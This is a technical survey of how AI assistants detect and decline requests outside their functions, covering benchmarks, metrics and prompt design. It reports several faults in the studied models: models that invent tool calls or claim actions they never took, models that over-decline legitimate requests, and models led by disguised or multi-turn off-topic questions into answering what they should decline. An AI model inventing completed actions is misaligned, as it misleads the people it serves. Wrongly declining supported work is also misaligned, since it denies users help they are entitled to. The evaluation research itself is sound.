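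Logs are also hard to obtain. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) concerns a manufacturing procurement chatbot whose owner, Axya, could not share customer conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons. The experiments used BANKING77 instead, with artificial noise to make the queries look more like real messages. A new assistant has no logs, and once it has been in use for a while, its logs record what people ask after they have learned what it can do.

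Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the queries in CLINC150, which has 22,500 supported queries across 150 intents and ten domains, plus 1,200 unsupported ones. Workers wrote some of the unsupported queries by mistake, while trying to match a supported intent. They wrote the rest from prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries from those prompts were unsupported, so somebody who knew all 150 intents had to check each one. Anyone who asks colleagues to write requests that the travel assistant can't handle should expect to discard some that it can.

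Larson and colleagues describe the unsupported queries in CLINC150 as often similar in topic to the supported ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that only four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. Both can be true, because a query can be near for an assistant that covers ten domains and far for one that covers only one. CLINC150 can show how a model handles assorted requests when its prompt has a long list of labels, but most of the unsupported queries are far for a narrow assistant. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the 1,000 unsupported queries in the test split and notes that two earlier studies of text clustering discarded them.

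A language model can write many unsupported requests that are close to supported ones, as one did for Ross and colleagues' *When2Call*. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method to test systems that answer from a retrieved document. They took 2,000 news articles from 2024 and had a model list the claims in each one. They then hid a third of the claims and asked the model to invent plausible replacements without seeing the article. After several rounds, the model discarded any claim that the article supported, turned each remaining claim into a question and removed questions that the article answered.

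People checked 216 of the questions, including some that the articles did answer, and found that 95% had the right label. *ELOQ* tests whether a model can detect that a relevant-looking document lacks the answer, not whether it can detect that no function does what a traveller wants, but the same method would work for both. A builder could hide `pay_fee` from the list, prompt a model several times for the missing function, and generate requests for any suggested functions that the assistant doesn't have, such as `cancel_flight` or `choose_seat`. One weakness is that models tend to write tidy, complete sentences, while a real traveller might type only "refund??".

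### Benchmarks that use whole prompts or functions

The setup in *OffTopicEval* comes closest to a prompt with in-context examples. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants. Each prompt gave a role, permitted and forbidden behaviour, a standard reply for unsupported requests, and examples of good answers and refusals. They had a model write 50 supported questions for each assistant. The unsupported requests were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam collection, and nearly all were far from anything such an assistant does. They also had a model disguise every exam question as a request in the assistant's own field while keeping the question itself intact.

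The disguised versions test whether somebody can trick the assistant into answering an exam question. That's a reasonable worry, but a traveller who asks for a refund isn't disguising anything. *OffTopicEval* can therefore compare how well prompts keep an assistant to its subject, but it can't show how the assistant treats near requests from ordinary users. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because every prompt also contains instructions.

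The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes both expert-curated and user-contributed functions and requests. In its irrelevance items, none of the available functions suits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, *bfcl v4*, lists 240 curated irrelevance items and 884 from users. A model that never called a function would pass them all. The matching set of user-contributed items that require a call has only 16, so each false decline changes the score on that set by about six percentage points. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the irrelevance items with BFCL's simple, solvable requests.

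Requests in the irrelevance part are often far from what the function does, which is why Ross and colleagues wrote nearer mismatches. Some are close, though, and these matter most. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that three fine-tuned models made between 6 and 17 errors on the 240 curated items, always where the function's name or arguments overlapped with the request. The standard set-up also has no worked examples in the prompt, so a builder who wants to use BFCL to learn about their effect would have to add some and compare the scores with and without them.

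Another part of BFCL, made up of multi-turn conversations, has a better design, but the official scoring doesn't use it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, noticed that many of these conversations come in two versions, identical except that one lacks a function or a detail at a certain turn. The model should act in the complete version and hold back in the other, but the official scorer skips the turn with the missing item. Liu and Han scored 223 such pairs by checking whether the model attempted a call that would change something, such as placing an order. A model that always acts, or always holds back, scores 50%. Scoring the pairs changed the ranking a good deal. The model that came first of seven on the pairs came sixth on the official score for the same items. For the travel assistant, a pair would be "Pay the seat fee" with `pay_fee` available and the same request with the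 function and its examples removed.

*AbstentionBench* contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Three of the datasets use deletion in a similar way, pairing an exam problem with a copy that lacks the information needed to solve it. The others cover false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion and questions with unknown answers. The benchmark can test whether adding examples to a prompt makes a model more or less likely in general to say that it can't answer, but not whether the model can identify what a particular assistant does.

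### The measures, with a worked case

Suppose the travel assistant receives 1,000 test requests, of which 150 are unsupported. Here "answered" means anything other than a decline.

| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Supported | 34 | 816 | 850 |
| Total | 94 | 906 | 1,000 |

Unsupported-request recall is the share of unsupported requests that the system declines, and precision is the share of declined requests that are unsupported. The false-decline rate is the share of supported requests that the system declines.

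$$\text{recall} = \frac{60}{150} = 40\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{60}{94} \approx 64\% \qquad \text{false-decline rate} = \frac{34}{850} = 4\%$$

Of the 906 answers sent, 90 (about 10%) should not have been. Accuracy on supported requests also depends on whether the answers were right. If 800 of the 816 answers to supported requests were right, accuracy is 800/850, or 94%. The denominator is 850 because Zhang and colleagues, like most others, count a false decline as an error.

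These figures are hard to summarize in one number. The system correctly chose whether to answer or decline in 876 of 1,000 cases, only 26 more than a system that never declined. Liu and Han average the rates of correctly answering and correctly declining, here 96% and 40%, which gives 68%, against 50% for never declining. Lei and colleagues use the harmonic mean of similar rates, which falls sharply when either is low. It gives 56% here and zero for a system that never declines.

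The test set also needs enough unsupported requests to measure recall precisely. With 150, a measured recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way at 95% confidence. With 15, the margin is about 25 points, which is too wide to distinguish the recall of most prompts.

Detectors give each request a score, and their results depend on where the builder sets the threshold, so they need further measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported request scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four supported requests score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.4 and 0.8. The unsupported request scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

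The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of supported requests that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsupported ones. In the small example, the detector has to catch both unsupported requests, so the threshold can't be above 0.4, and it also flags the supported request at 0.6. The resulting rate is 25%, which would mean over 200 false declines among the 850 supported requests in the worked case, despite the good AUROC. Some papers instead report the share of unsupported requests that get through when the system accepts 95% of supported ones, so readers should check which version a paper uses.

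Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, including any answer to an unsupported request. The assistant's coverage is 90.6%. Its risk is 106/906, or 11.7%, because it answered 90 unsupported requests and gave wrong answers to 16 supported ones. Only 850 requests can have a correct answer, so any system that answers 906 must get at least 56 wrong, a risk of 6.2%. To get below that level, the assistant would have to decline more requests. Plotting risk against coverage for many thresholds shows how much declining more requests lowers the risk.

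### When the traffic changes

In practice, the share of unsupported requests is rarely the same as in the test set. It is 18% in CLINC150's test split, but 42%, 54% and 72% for the three chatbots in *HINT3*. If recall is $r$, the false-decline rate is $f$ and the share of unsupported requests is $s$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + f(1-s)} \qquad \text{bad share of answers} = \frac{(1-r)s}{(1-r)s + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

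where "bad" counts only answers to unsupported requests. The table keeps recall at 40% and the false-decline rate at 4%.

| Unsupported share of traffic | Precision | Answers that should not have gone out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 3% |
| 15% | 64% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 38% |
| 75% | 97% | 65% |

As unsupported traffic grows, precision improves and the answers get worse, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A team that watched only precision would think things were going well. Recall, the false-decline rate and AUROC don't depend on the share of unsupported requests, so a builder can include as many of them in the test as it takes to measure recall well, then use the formulas to estimate results in real traffic. This works only if the mix of requests within the supported and unsupported groups stays the same. A sudden wave of refund requests after a strike, for example, would change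 recall too.

### Ways a test can mislead

A test with only far unsupported requests can make almost any system look safe. Even a mixed test can hide failures on near requests if the builder reports only one figure. The assistant's 60 correct declines might consist of 58 out of 100 far requests and 2 out of 50 near ones. Overall recall is still 40%, but the assistant lets through nearly every refund request.

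Models may also have seen public test sets in training. CLINC150 has been available since 2019 and BANKING77 since 2020, and a model that has memorized their labels will do better on them than on a new assistant's traffic. Peng and colleagues chose news from 2024 because most of the models they tested had earlier training data, but that protection won't last as new models appear. Unpublished requests written by the builder are safer for the final test set.

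Tuning on the test set causes a similar error on a smaller scale. Larson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate validation data. Arora and colleagues instead showed results at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 to find the upper limit of each system's performance. A builder who picks the best threshold from such a chart shouldn't expect to match that result in use. Choosing the best prompt on the test set causes the same problem. If a builder tries 20 equally good prompts on the 150 unsupported requests and their errors are independent, the best will appear about 7 points better than it really is. Prompts usually share errors, so the gap is probably smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on a fresh final set avoids it.

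The last problem is recognising when a free-text reply declines a request. A script that searches for "sorry" or "cannot" will miss "Refunds are handled by our service desk, who will be happy to help", and will wrongly count "Sorry for the wait, your flight is now on 4 May". Checking whether the model wrote a function call is more reliable, but it doesn't distinguish a polite decline from an invented confirmation. Another language model can judge the replies, provided that people check a sample of its verdicts. The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it was wrong equally often on declines and on other replies, a system that declined 90% of unsupported requests would appear to decline only 80%. Peng and colleagues' judge, which only had to decide whether a reply had cleared up the confusion in a question, was right 98% of the time on the human-labelled sample.

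## How often models answer unsupported requests

In published tests, language models have declined between none and nearly all of the unsupported requests. The tests differ in how similar the unsupported requests are to supported ones, what counts as declining, and whether the prompt contains examples, so a figure from one test can't be used as an estimate for another.

### Intent labels in 2023 and 2024

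*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how in-context examples affect whether a model declines unsupported requests, and it is also one of the oldest. The test used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompt listed the supported intents, told the model to answer "unknown" if none of them fitted, and gave zero, one, three or five examples of each intent, but no examples of unsupported requests. The number of supported intents ranged from 5 to 40, and the unsupported requests always came from 20 other intents. The table gives recall on the unsupported requests.

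| Supported intents | No examples | 1 per intent | 3 per intent | 5 per intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 65.8% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 54.4% | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 45.6% | 40.9% | 32.8% |

With 40 intents, increasing the number of examples per intent from one to five lowered recall on unsupported requests from 45.6% to 32.8% but raised accuracy on supported requests from 76.5% to 86.8%. A builder who tested only supported requests would have missed the drop in recall.

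More examples did not always mean less declining, though, because recall with no examples was only 31.9%. If each answered example only made a decline less likely, as in the two-rule illustration, the first example should have lowered recall too. That example probably helped by showing what each label meant. ChatGPT mistakenly filed a question about a cancelled top-up under `declined_transfer`, and an example or two might prevent such mistakes.

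The best number of examples per intent fell as the number of intents grew, from five with 5 or 10 intents to three with 20 and one with 30 or 40. The best prompt for each number of intents held between 25 and 60 examples in total, so the total number of examples, or the length of the prompt, may matter more than the number per intent. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that examples of supported intents act as noise when the model judges unsupported ones. They picked the examples at random and give no margins of error for these figures, so I would not rely on differences of a few points.

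The length of the intent list had a bigger effect than the examples did. With five examples per intent, recall fell from 88.9% to 32.8% as the list grew from 5 intents to 40. The recall of a small classifier trained on a full set of labelled data fell only from 90.9% to 77.3%. The similarity of unsupported requests to supported ones also mattered. In tests without examples, ChatGPT declined 22.2% of unsupported requests when half the intents in BANKING77 were supported, and 37.3% when half of those in CLINC150 were, even though the CLINC150 list was about twice as long.

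Using a stronger model barely improved the detection of unsupported requests. With 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4 labelled 87.5% of supported requests correctly, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but its recall on unsupported requests was 49.5%, compared with ChatGPT's 48.5%.

Wang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents without examples, and in about 8.5% of cases it returned neither a supported label nor "unknown". For example, it answered "math" when asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100. That label describes the question well but wasn't on the list.

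Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, used a set-up closer to a working system. For each request, a search picked the most similar examples of each intent. The prompt included these examples, described the intents and asked the model to reason before answering. They tested seven models on the three *HINT3* chatbots and three private sets of shopping queries (ALC, ADP and OADP), and recall varied greatly.

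| Model | Mattresses | Supplements | Gaming | ALC | ADP | OADP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant v1 | 23% | 24% | 12% | 74% | 14% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude v2 | 69% | 70% | 58% | 95% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74% | 72% | 56% | 96% | 59% | 4% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 44% | 40% | 95% | 44% | 4% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 38% | 21% | 78% | 15% | 2% | 33% |
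| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 39% | 46% | 91% | 26% | 4% | 41% |
| Mistral Large | 65% | 77% | 60% | 95% | 62% | 27% | 64% |

OADP uses the same examples as ADP, but its requests come from a question-and-answer forum and cover more kinds of product. Claude 3 Haiku's recall dropped from 59% on ADP to 4% on OADP, where it declined only 2 of 56 unsupported requests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the labels, fell only from 0.715 to 0.619. A team tracking only F1 could easily miss that the model had almost stopped declining unsupported requests.

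The table can't show how the examples affected the results, because the number of examples per intent can differ from cell to cell. Arora and colleagues tried between 0 and 20 and reported whichever setting gave the best F1 score on the same requests, which also inflates the F1 scores.

One controlled experiment used 20 narrow intents about laptops, such as asking for one within a budget, and merged up to five of them into a single broader intent. As the intents became broader or more numerous, the language models got worse at separating supported requests from unsupported ones, and their performance fell more than that of a small fine-tuned classifier. Accuracy on supported requests barely changed when the intents became broader, so an ordinary accuracy check would again miss the problem. This suggests that replacing `change_flight` and `pay_fee` with one `manage_booking` function would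 make the travel assistant more likely to accept a refund request.

All the models in these two studies are now obsolete. Grote and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on intent labels by comparing ways to word the option to decline.

### Calls when no function fits

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the irrelevance items from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Leading models passed 80.2% of the items on average, and open-source models passed 62.5%. The leading group included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, but also Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so its average may understate what the strongest models can do.

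Any reply without a function call passes, even "Your refund is on its way", so these models properly declined at most 80.2% of the time. BFCL's standard set-up leaves out in-context examples, so the figure does not measure their effect.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that models call irrelevant functions because they reason too little, but they didn't test this on the irrelevance items. Some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. When they trained models to solve maths problems with tools and rewarded only correct final answers, tool calls rose by as much as 65%.

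Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at declining unsupported requests. The October 2026 paper *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives a clear example.

The agent in this 2026 paper passed 75.0% of irrelevance items, which are requests that should not lead to a function call, while its base model passed about 90%. All 14,999 conversations in the agent's main training set contained a call, so the set had no examples of such requests. In the sampled failures, the agent called the function closest in topic and made up any arguments the request didn't supply. The travel assistant's six examples also all end in a call, though six examples in a prompt have much less influence than thousands of training conversations.

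Evaluations of the newest models often don't measure how frequently they answer unsupported requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models, including the GPT-5.6 family, on BFCL and reported accuracy as the share of items in which every required call is present and correct. That measure can't show what a model does when no call is required.

### Reasoning and tool hallucination

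In a 2025 study, Yin and colleagues found that models that reason before they act are less likely to notice that no function fits. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. In the first test, the user asked for a tool by name, but the prompt offered none. In the second, the user described a task and the prompt offered a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model marked a response as a hallucination if the tested model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one, or answered as though it had information that only the missing tool could provide.

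| Model | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, standard | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

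The reasoning version hallucinated more in all eight pairs of models tested, including two not shown here. Some of the gaps are small, such as 12 responses against 16 for Qwen3-8B with no tools, so the consistency across model families is stronger evidence than any single row.

To test whether reasoning itself increases tool hallucination, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with and without a written reasoning step before each call. Hallucination in the no-tool test rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the step and reached 90.2% with it. They attribute the gap to the reasoning step, but the model that reasoned also learned the task far better, scoring 0.45 against 0.28 (both started at 0.22), so part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly each model had learned to call tools. A second experiment is harder to explain this way, because training the same base model on school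 maths problems, with no tools involved, also increased tool hallucination.

The prompts in these tests contained no worked example requests and didn't mention declining as an option. Adding a line that forbade the use of tools not provided lowered the worst affected model's rate in the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* covers 20 models, most of them from 2024. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Within the Llama 3.1 family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

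AbstentionBench's best-known result is that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from comparing two reasoning models, a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models often filled in missing details themselves. Doubt appeared more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which resembles the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a model's internal state can carry information its answer doesn't reflect.

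Two further experiments support the result. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. They also followed one open model through each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, which taught the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences, and fell during the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. The argument about scoring in the previous sections predicts this. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

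### Assistants with a restricted role

*OffTopicEval* is the only one of the recent tests that puts examples of both answers and refusals in every prompt. The table gives some of Lei and colleagues' English results for supported questions, plain exam questions and disguised versions of the same exam questions.

| Model | Acceptance of supported questions | Refusal of plain exam questions | Refusal of disguised ones |
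|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

The best models of 2025 had largely solved the plain version of the task, but its requests are far from the supported ones, and results could be much worse for requests that are closer. Mistral 24B scored well on unsupported requests, but the first column implies that it also wrongly declined 27% of supported ones. In Hindi, it declined 99.7% of the plain unsupported questions and about half of the supported ones.

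Reasoning had no consistent effect on refusal rates. With thinking switched on, refusal of plain questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and from 99.0% to 47.7% for the 8-billion model, but rose from 81.9% to 99.5% for the 30-billion model and from 59.6% to 92.1% for the 4-billion model. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable. It did so on average across the Qwen-3 sizes, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

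Another experiment tested whether a model refuses less often after it has already answered an off-topic question. The conversation, with a human resources assistant, opened with a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, followed by a second off-topic question. Compared with a fresh conversation, Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all the plain questions but far fewer of the disguised ones. An answered off-topic question stays in the context, where it works much like an in-context example of answering when the assistant should decline. If the travel assistant invents a refund in its first reply, a builder should expect its second reply to be less reliable.

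### Conflicting results and missing experiments

Across the tests, skill at supported requests is a poor guide to whether a model will decline unsupported ones. Yin and colleagues' reasoning-trained model improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but its tool hallucination rose sharply. Measured failure rates vary much more between studies. Liu and colleagues' models almost never called a randomly paired function, while Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 36.2% of Yin and colleagues' irrelevant-tool cases. This is probably because Liu and colleagues counted only calls, while Yin and colleagues' judge also counted invented tools and made-up answers. Published rates are therefore hard to compare without first checking what each study counted.

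The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Yin and colleagues and *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning did harm, Lei and colleagues found both harm and benefit, and Liu and colleagues found that it reduced wrong calls by Qwen3-14B on near requests. Training that rewards only correct answers seems a more plausible cause of the harm than reasoning itself, since a model can learn to reason while being rewarded for declining as well as for correct answers. None of these studies directly compares the two possible causes.

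Few recent studies vary the in-context examples. Wang and colleagues systematically varied the number of examples, but on a model from 2023. Liu and colleagues added a single refusal example to the prompt of one small model. The other tests either omit examples or keep them fixed, so published figures don't show whether a current model declines less often when given five examples per function than when given one.

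Builders can test how the number of examples affects their own system by running the same test set with zero, one and two examples per function. With 150 unsupported requests, a drop of about 13 points, like the one Wang and colleagues saw between one and five examples, would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

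## Writing the prompt: the option to decline and the choice of examples

The travel assistant's instruction is "Turn the request into one function call", so a model that obeys it can't decline. A builder can add an output for declining, examples that use it, a method of choosing examples for each request, and a stricter instruction. Any of these changes can prevent wrong calls but can also cause false declines, so the builder should rerun the development set after each one.

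### An output for declining

The smallest change is a function that means "none of these". It does nothing except make the application send a standard reply.

```
Turn the request into one function call.
book_flight(city, date): books a new flight
change_flight(date): moves the current booking to another date
pay_fee(type): takes payment of a "baggage" or "seat" fee
ask(detail): asks the traveller for a missing detail
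decline(): for requests that no other function can serve
Current booking: Lisbon, 3 May.
```

(the six examples, as before)
```

The prompt also adds descriptions, because the examples alone don't show what each function can't do. Without `ask`, the model might use `decline` for "Change my flight", which the system supports once it has a date. Prompts for labelling tasks can use the same design. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), one prompt lists the intents and defines an out-of-scope label, so the model recognises intents and rejects requests in a single reply.

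The other design asks about the boundary in a separate request, before the model writes any call.

```
(the function descriptions, as above)
Can one of these functions do what the traveller asks?
Answer yes or no.
```

Grote and colleagues compared the two designs on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a third set of labelled queries with 64 intents. They used four open models: Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Phi-4 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In implicit prompting, the model names the intent or answers "unknown" if unsure. In explicit prompting, it only classifies the request as an outlier or not, so the builder needs a second prompt to get the label. Every prompt included the five known examples most similar to the request. Another version of each design added five random examples of unknown requests.

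They treated 20% of the intents as unknown and ran each prompt five times on every pairing of model and dataset, for 60 results per prompt. They compared prompts using effect sizes between −1 and 1, where 1 means one prompt beat the other in every matched pair. Implicit prompts had better precision, with effects of at least 0.98. The explicit prompt without unknown examples had the best recall, with effects of at least 0.96, and the best F1 score.

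Unknown examples slightly improved the implicit prompts on all three measures. They made the explicit prompt more precise, though still less precise than the implicit prompts, but reduced its recall to about the implicit prompts' level. The paper states the opposite about the explicit prompt in one sentence, but that sentence conflicts with the paper's own effect sizes. Based on these results, a builder who asks the separate question should leave out the unknown examples.

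The test set included every unknown request but only 40% of the known ones, so about 38% of the test requests were unknown if the intents were of equal size. Precision would be lower for an assistant where only 15% of requests are unsupported, but the ranking of the prompts would stay the same if their recall and false-decline rates did not change.

A separate question also lets the application enforce the answer. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with a true statement about the wrong year, place or person. When asked separately whether the statement applied, the models correctly said it didn't in 62% of cases, and they accepted every true statement that did apply. But among the questions they could answer correctly without any statement, they still chose the wrong option that the statement supported in 20% of the cases where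 they had judged it inapplicable. An application that stopped at "not applicable" would have prevented those errors, though it would have missed the mismatches that the models failed to notice.

A builder can use both designs in sequence, but their false declines add up. Suppose the separate question catches 70% of unsupported requests and wrongly declines 8% of supported ones, and the main prompt catches 40% of the unsupported requests that reach it and wrongly declines 4% of the supported ones. If the errors are independent, the combined recall is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 82\%$, and the false-decline rate is $1 - 0.92 \times 0.96 \approx 12\%$. Two prompts to the same model probably share many errors, so the real gain in recall would be smaller.

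A different kind of classifier may share fewer errors with language models. Grote and colleagues compared the majority vote of their four language models, given the implicit prompt without unknown examples, with the majority vote of three conventional classifiers built for small training sets. Each conventional classifier used a confidence threshold to reject requests.

| | Known requests | Unknown requests |
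|---|---|---|
| Both groups right | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the language models right | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Only the conventional classifiers right | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Both groups wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |

The language models caught 42% of unknown requests and the classifiers 38%. Declining whenever either group classifies a request as unknown would raise recall to 61%. This rule would wrongly decline at most 15.4% of known requests, the share on which at least one group made an error, and the true figure would be lower because some of those errors were wrong labels rather than declined requests. Grote and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model but did not test a combined system. The language models might also have caught more unknown requests with the explicit prompt.

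### Examples that end in a decline

The instruction now allows the model to decline, but all six examples still end in a call. In the two-rule illustration, adding an example of a decline made the next decline more likely. With the explicit prompts, however, recall was highest when every example was marked as an inlier, and it fell when the examples also included outliers.

One possible reason, which Grote and colleagues raise as a concern, is that examples of unknown requests lead the model to treat "unknown" as one more class, defined by the topics of those examples. A travel assistant whose only declined examples concern refunds could learn to use `decline` only for refunds, and then book a flight for someone who wants a hotel. The drop in recall for explicit prompts fits this account, since a model that applied a narrower definition of an outlier would flag fewer requests and be right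 more often when it did. The slight improvement for implicit prompts fits it less well, and the experiment did not vary the topics of the unknown examples.

Varied examples should reduce the risk, and so should examples that differ from supported requests only in the action requested. The lines below pair supported and unsupported requests on the same subject.

```
Change my flight to 5 May              -> change_flight(date="5 May")
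Change the name on my ticket           -> decline()
Pay the baggage fee                    -> pay_fee(type="baggage")
Email me a receipt for the baggage fee -> decline()
Write a poem about Lisbon              -> decline()
```

The baggage fee appears in both a call and a decline, so the model can't sort these requests by subject alone. This design is a guess based on the evidence on surface fit, which also includes a reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a complete worked refusal with a matching function definition, wrong calls roughly doubled. The lines above are much shorter, but only a test will show whether they avoid this problem.

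Lei and colleagues use a similar mixture when they prompt a model to judge whether a question belongs to an assistant's domain, with one example inside the domain, one near it and one far from it. The near example is a question about diabetes in adults, put to an adviser on children's nutrition, and the far one is a request for a small-claims assistant to train an image-recognition model. Most of the declined examples for the travel assistant should probably be near its domain, since the best models in Lei and colleagues' tests already refused almost all plain exam questions. A far example adds only one line, though, and may help a smaller model.

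No experiment described here shows how many declined examples to use. Grote and colleagues always used five, picked at random, so they didn't test different numbers or compare near examples with far ones. A builder could start with three, as above, and compare the results with none and with six. The builder should mix the declined examples in with the others, because models can be sensitive to the order of examples. Grote and colleagues shuffled theirs for this reason.

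The builder can check for topic learning by grouping the unsupported requests in the development set by topic, such as refunds, hotels and name changes. The prompt above includes an example of a declined name change but none for refunds or hotels. If recall rises only for name changes, the model has learned a topic, whereas a rise in every group means it has learned something more general. Overall recall can hide this difference, especially if the same person wrote the examples and the test requests.

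### Examples chosen for each request

Six examples and three declines fit easily into a prompt, but an assistant with hundreds of functions has to choose examples for each request, often by similarity. The system converts every stored example and the incoming request into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then puts the examples nearest to the request in the prompt.

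Choosing examples by similarity can make it harder for the model to decline unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. For "Refund my cancelled flight", the nearest stored examples are probably the two date changes, so the prompt contains two similar requests that both end in a call. It helps to store declined requests as well. A store can hold hundreds of them, and the search brings up a declined cancellation when someone asks for a refund and a declined hotel booking when someone asks for a room. Grote and colleagues chose the known examples by similarity but the unknown ones at random, and they suggest trying similarity for those too.

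Requests with similar wording can require different actions. Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024), in *Plan with Code*, addressed this in a system where GPT-4 wrote automated workflows using about 700 functions. They trained the search model so that two requests counted as similar if their correct workflows shared many functions. With five examples in the prompt, this cut the share of workflows containing a made-up function name by 3.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary search. With 20 examples, the improvement was only 1.2 points, presumably because a larger selection is likely to include a useful example either way.

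The number of examples mattered more. In their companion paper, *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) report that going from five to 20 examples with the ordinary search cut made-up function names by 7.3 points and made-up argument names by 15.2. All these requests were supported, so the results don't conflict with the 2023 ChatGPT tests, in which more examples per intent sometimes lowered recall on unsupported requests. With five examples and the ordinary search, adding definitions of the functions used in the examples also cut made-up argument names by 20.2 points.

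A search always returns the nearest examples, even if none is close. To test this case, Bassamzadeh and Methani chose ten functions and removed every workflow that used them from the training data. They then gave the system 136 requests that needed one of those functions. The prompt included definitions of functions that matched the request, but the examples had low similarity to it. The system could serve all these requests, so this tested generalisation, and declining would always have been wrong. They compared the system with Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing code, which they had fine-tuned on the same reduced data.

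| Measure | GPT-4 with examples, compared with fine-tuned Codex | |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct workflow, from 0 to 1 | +0.07 | better |
| Workflows with a made-up function name | −1.98 points | better |
| Workflows with invalid syntax | +12.23 points | worse |
| Workflows with a made-up argument name | +13.11 points | worse |

(The paper's text gives the improvement in function names as 1.5 points.) The similarity score compares the order of functions in the generated and correct workflows, and is zero for any workflow with invalid syntax. GPT-4 scored higher even though many more of its workflows had invalid syntax, so its valid workflows must have been considerably closer to the correct ones. The improvement in function names is less certain, because Bassamzadeh and Methani calculated that rate only from valid workflows, and GPT-4 had fewer of them.

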